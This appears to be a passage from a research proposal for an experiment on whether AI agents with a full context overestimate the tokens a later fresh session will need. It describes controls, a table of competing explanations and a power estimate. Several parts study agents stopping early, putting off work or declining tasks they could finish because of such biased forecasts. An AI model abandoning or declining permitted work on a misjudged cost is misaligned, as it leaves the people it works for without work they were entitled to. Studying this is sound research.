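The experimenter should tell every agent how many tokens of context it is using, what the limit is, and that the later session will start empty. This prevents the mistake that Sonnet 4.5 seems to have made. They should state the count only once, because a running countdown can cause concern in Fable 5.

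Stating the count could itself bias the forecast, because a large number in the prompt can raise a model's estimates even when it is irrelevant. To measure this effect, the experimenter could tell some agents with an empty context that another agent is currently processing 110,000 tokens per step. To check for imitation, the experimenter could tell others a story about having worked all day.

Compaction is another test. If it cuts the current step from 110,000 to 60,000 tokens, an agent with α = 0.2 should lower its forecast from 30,000 to 20,000, and a reset should lower it to 10,000. A habit of wrapping up late in a session would not predict these figures.

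The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Forecasts for the fresh session | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Projection bias | Higher when the context is full | Forecasts for a late step are too low when the context is empty |
| General underestimation | Too low in both groups | Forecasts for a late step are also too low in both groups |
| Learning from earlier work | The same once total work and information are equal | New information changes forecasts, but the order of the jobs does not |
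| Wrong belief about the limit | The same once agents know the count and the limit | Hiding the limit brings early stops back |
| Pull of a large number | Higher when the context is full | Another agent's figure has the same effect |
| Imitation of tired people | Higher after a long job | The story about working all day has the same effect |
| Habit of wrapping up | The same in both groups | Agents with a full context still stop sooner |
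| Present bias | The same in both groups | Agents put off work whenever they can, whatever their context |

The experiment would need many forecasts, since they vary widely. If individual forecasts had a standard deviation of 20,000 tokens and each group gave 100 independent forecasts, the estimate of α would have a standard error of about 0.03. The forecasts should also cover many tasks, because forecasts for the same task could all share one mistake.

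A strong agent might also work out the right answer from the token counts, and its α would then be near zero. Comparing its quick answers with its answers after step-by-step reasoning would show whether the reasoning had corrected a bias.

To test whether the bias makes agents abandon work, the experiment would also have to let them accept or decline the later task, because even a clearly positive α would show only that their forecasts are biased. Suppose finishing the task justified using up to 20,000 tokens per step. Agents that forecast 30,000 should decline it, although it would actually take only 10,000. If they accepted it as often as the agents with an empty context, their biased forecasts would not be affecting their decisions.
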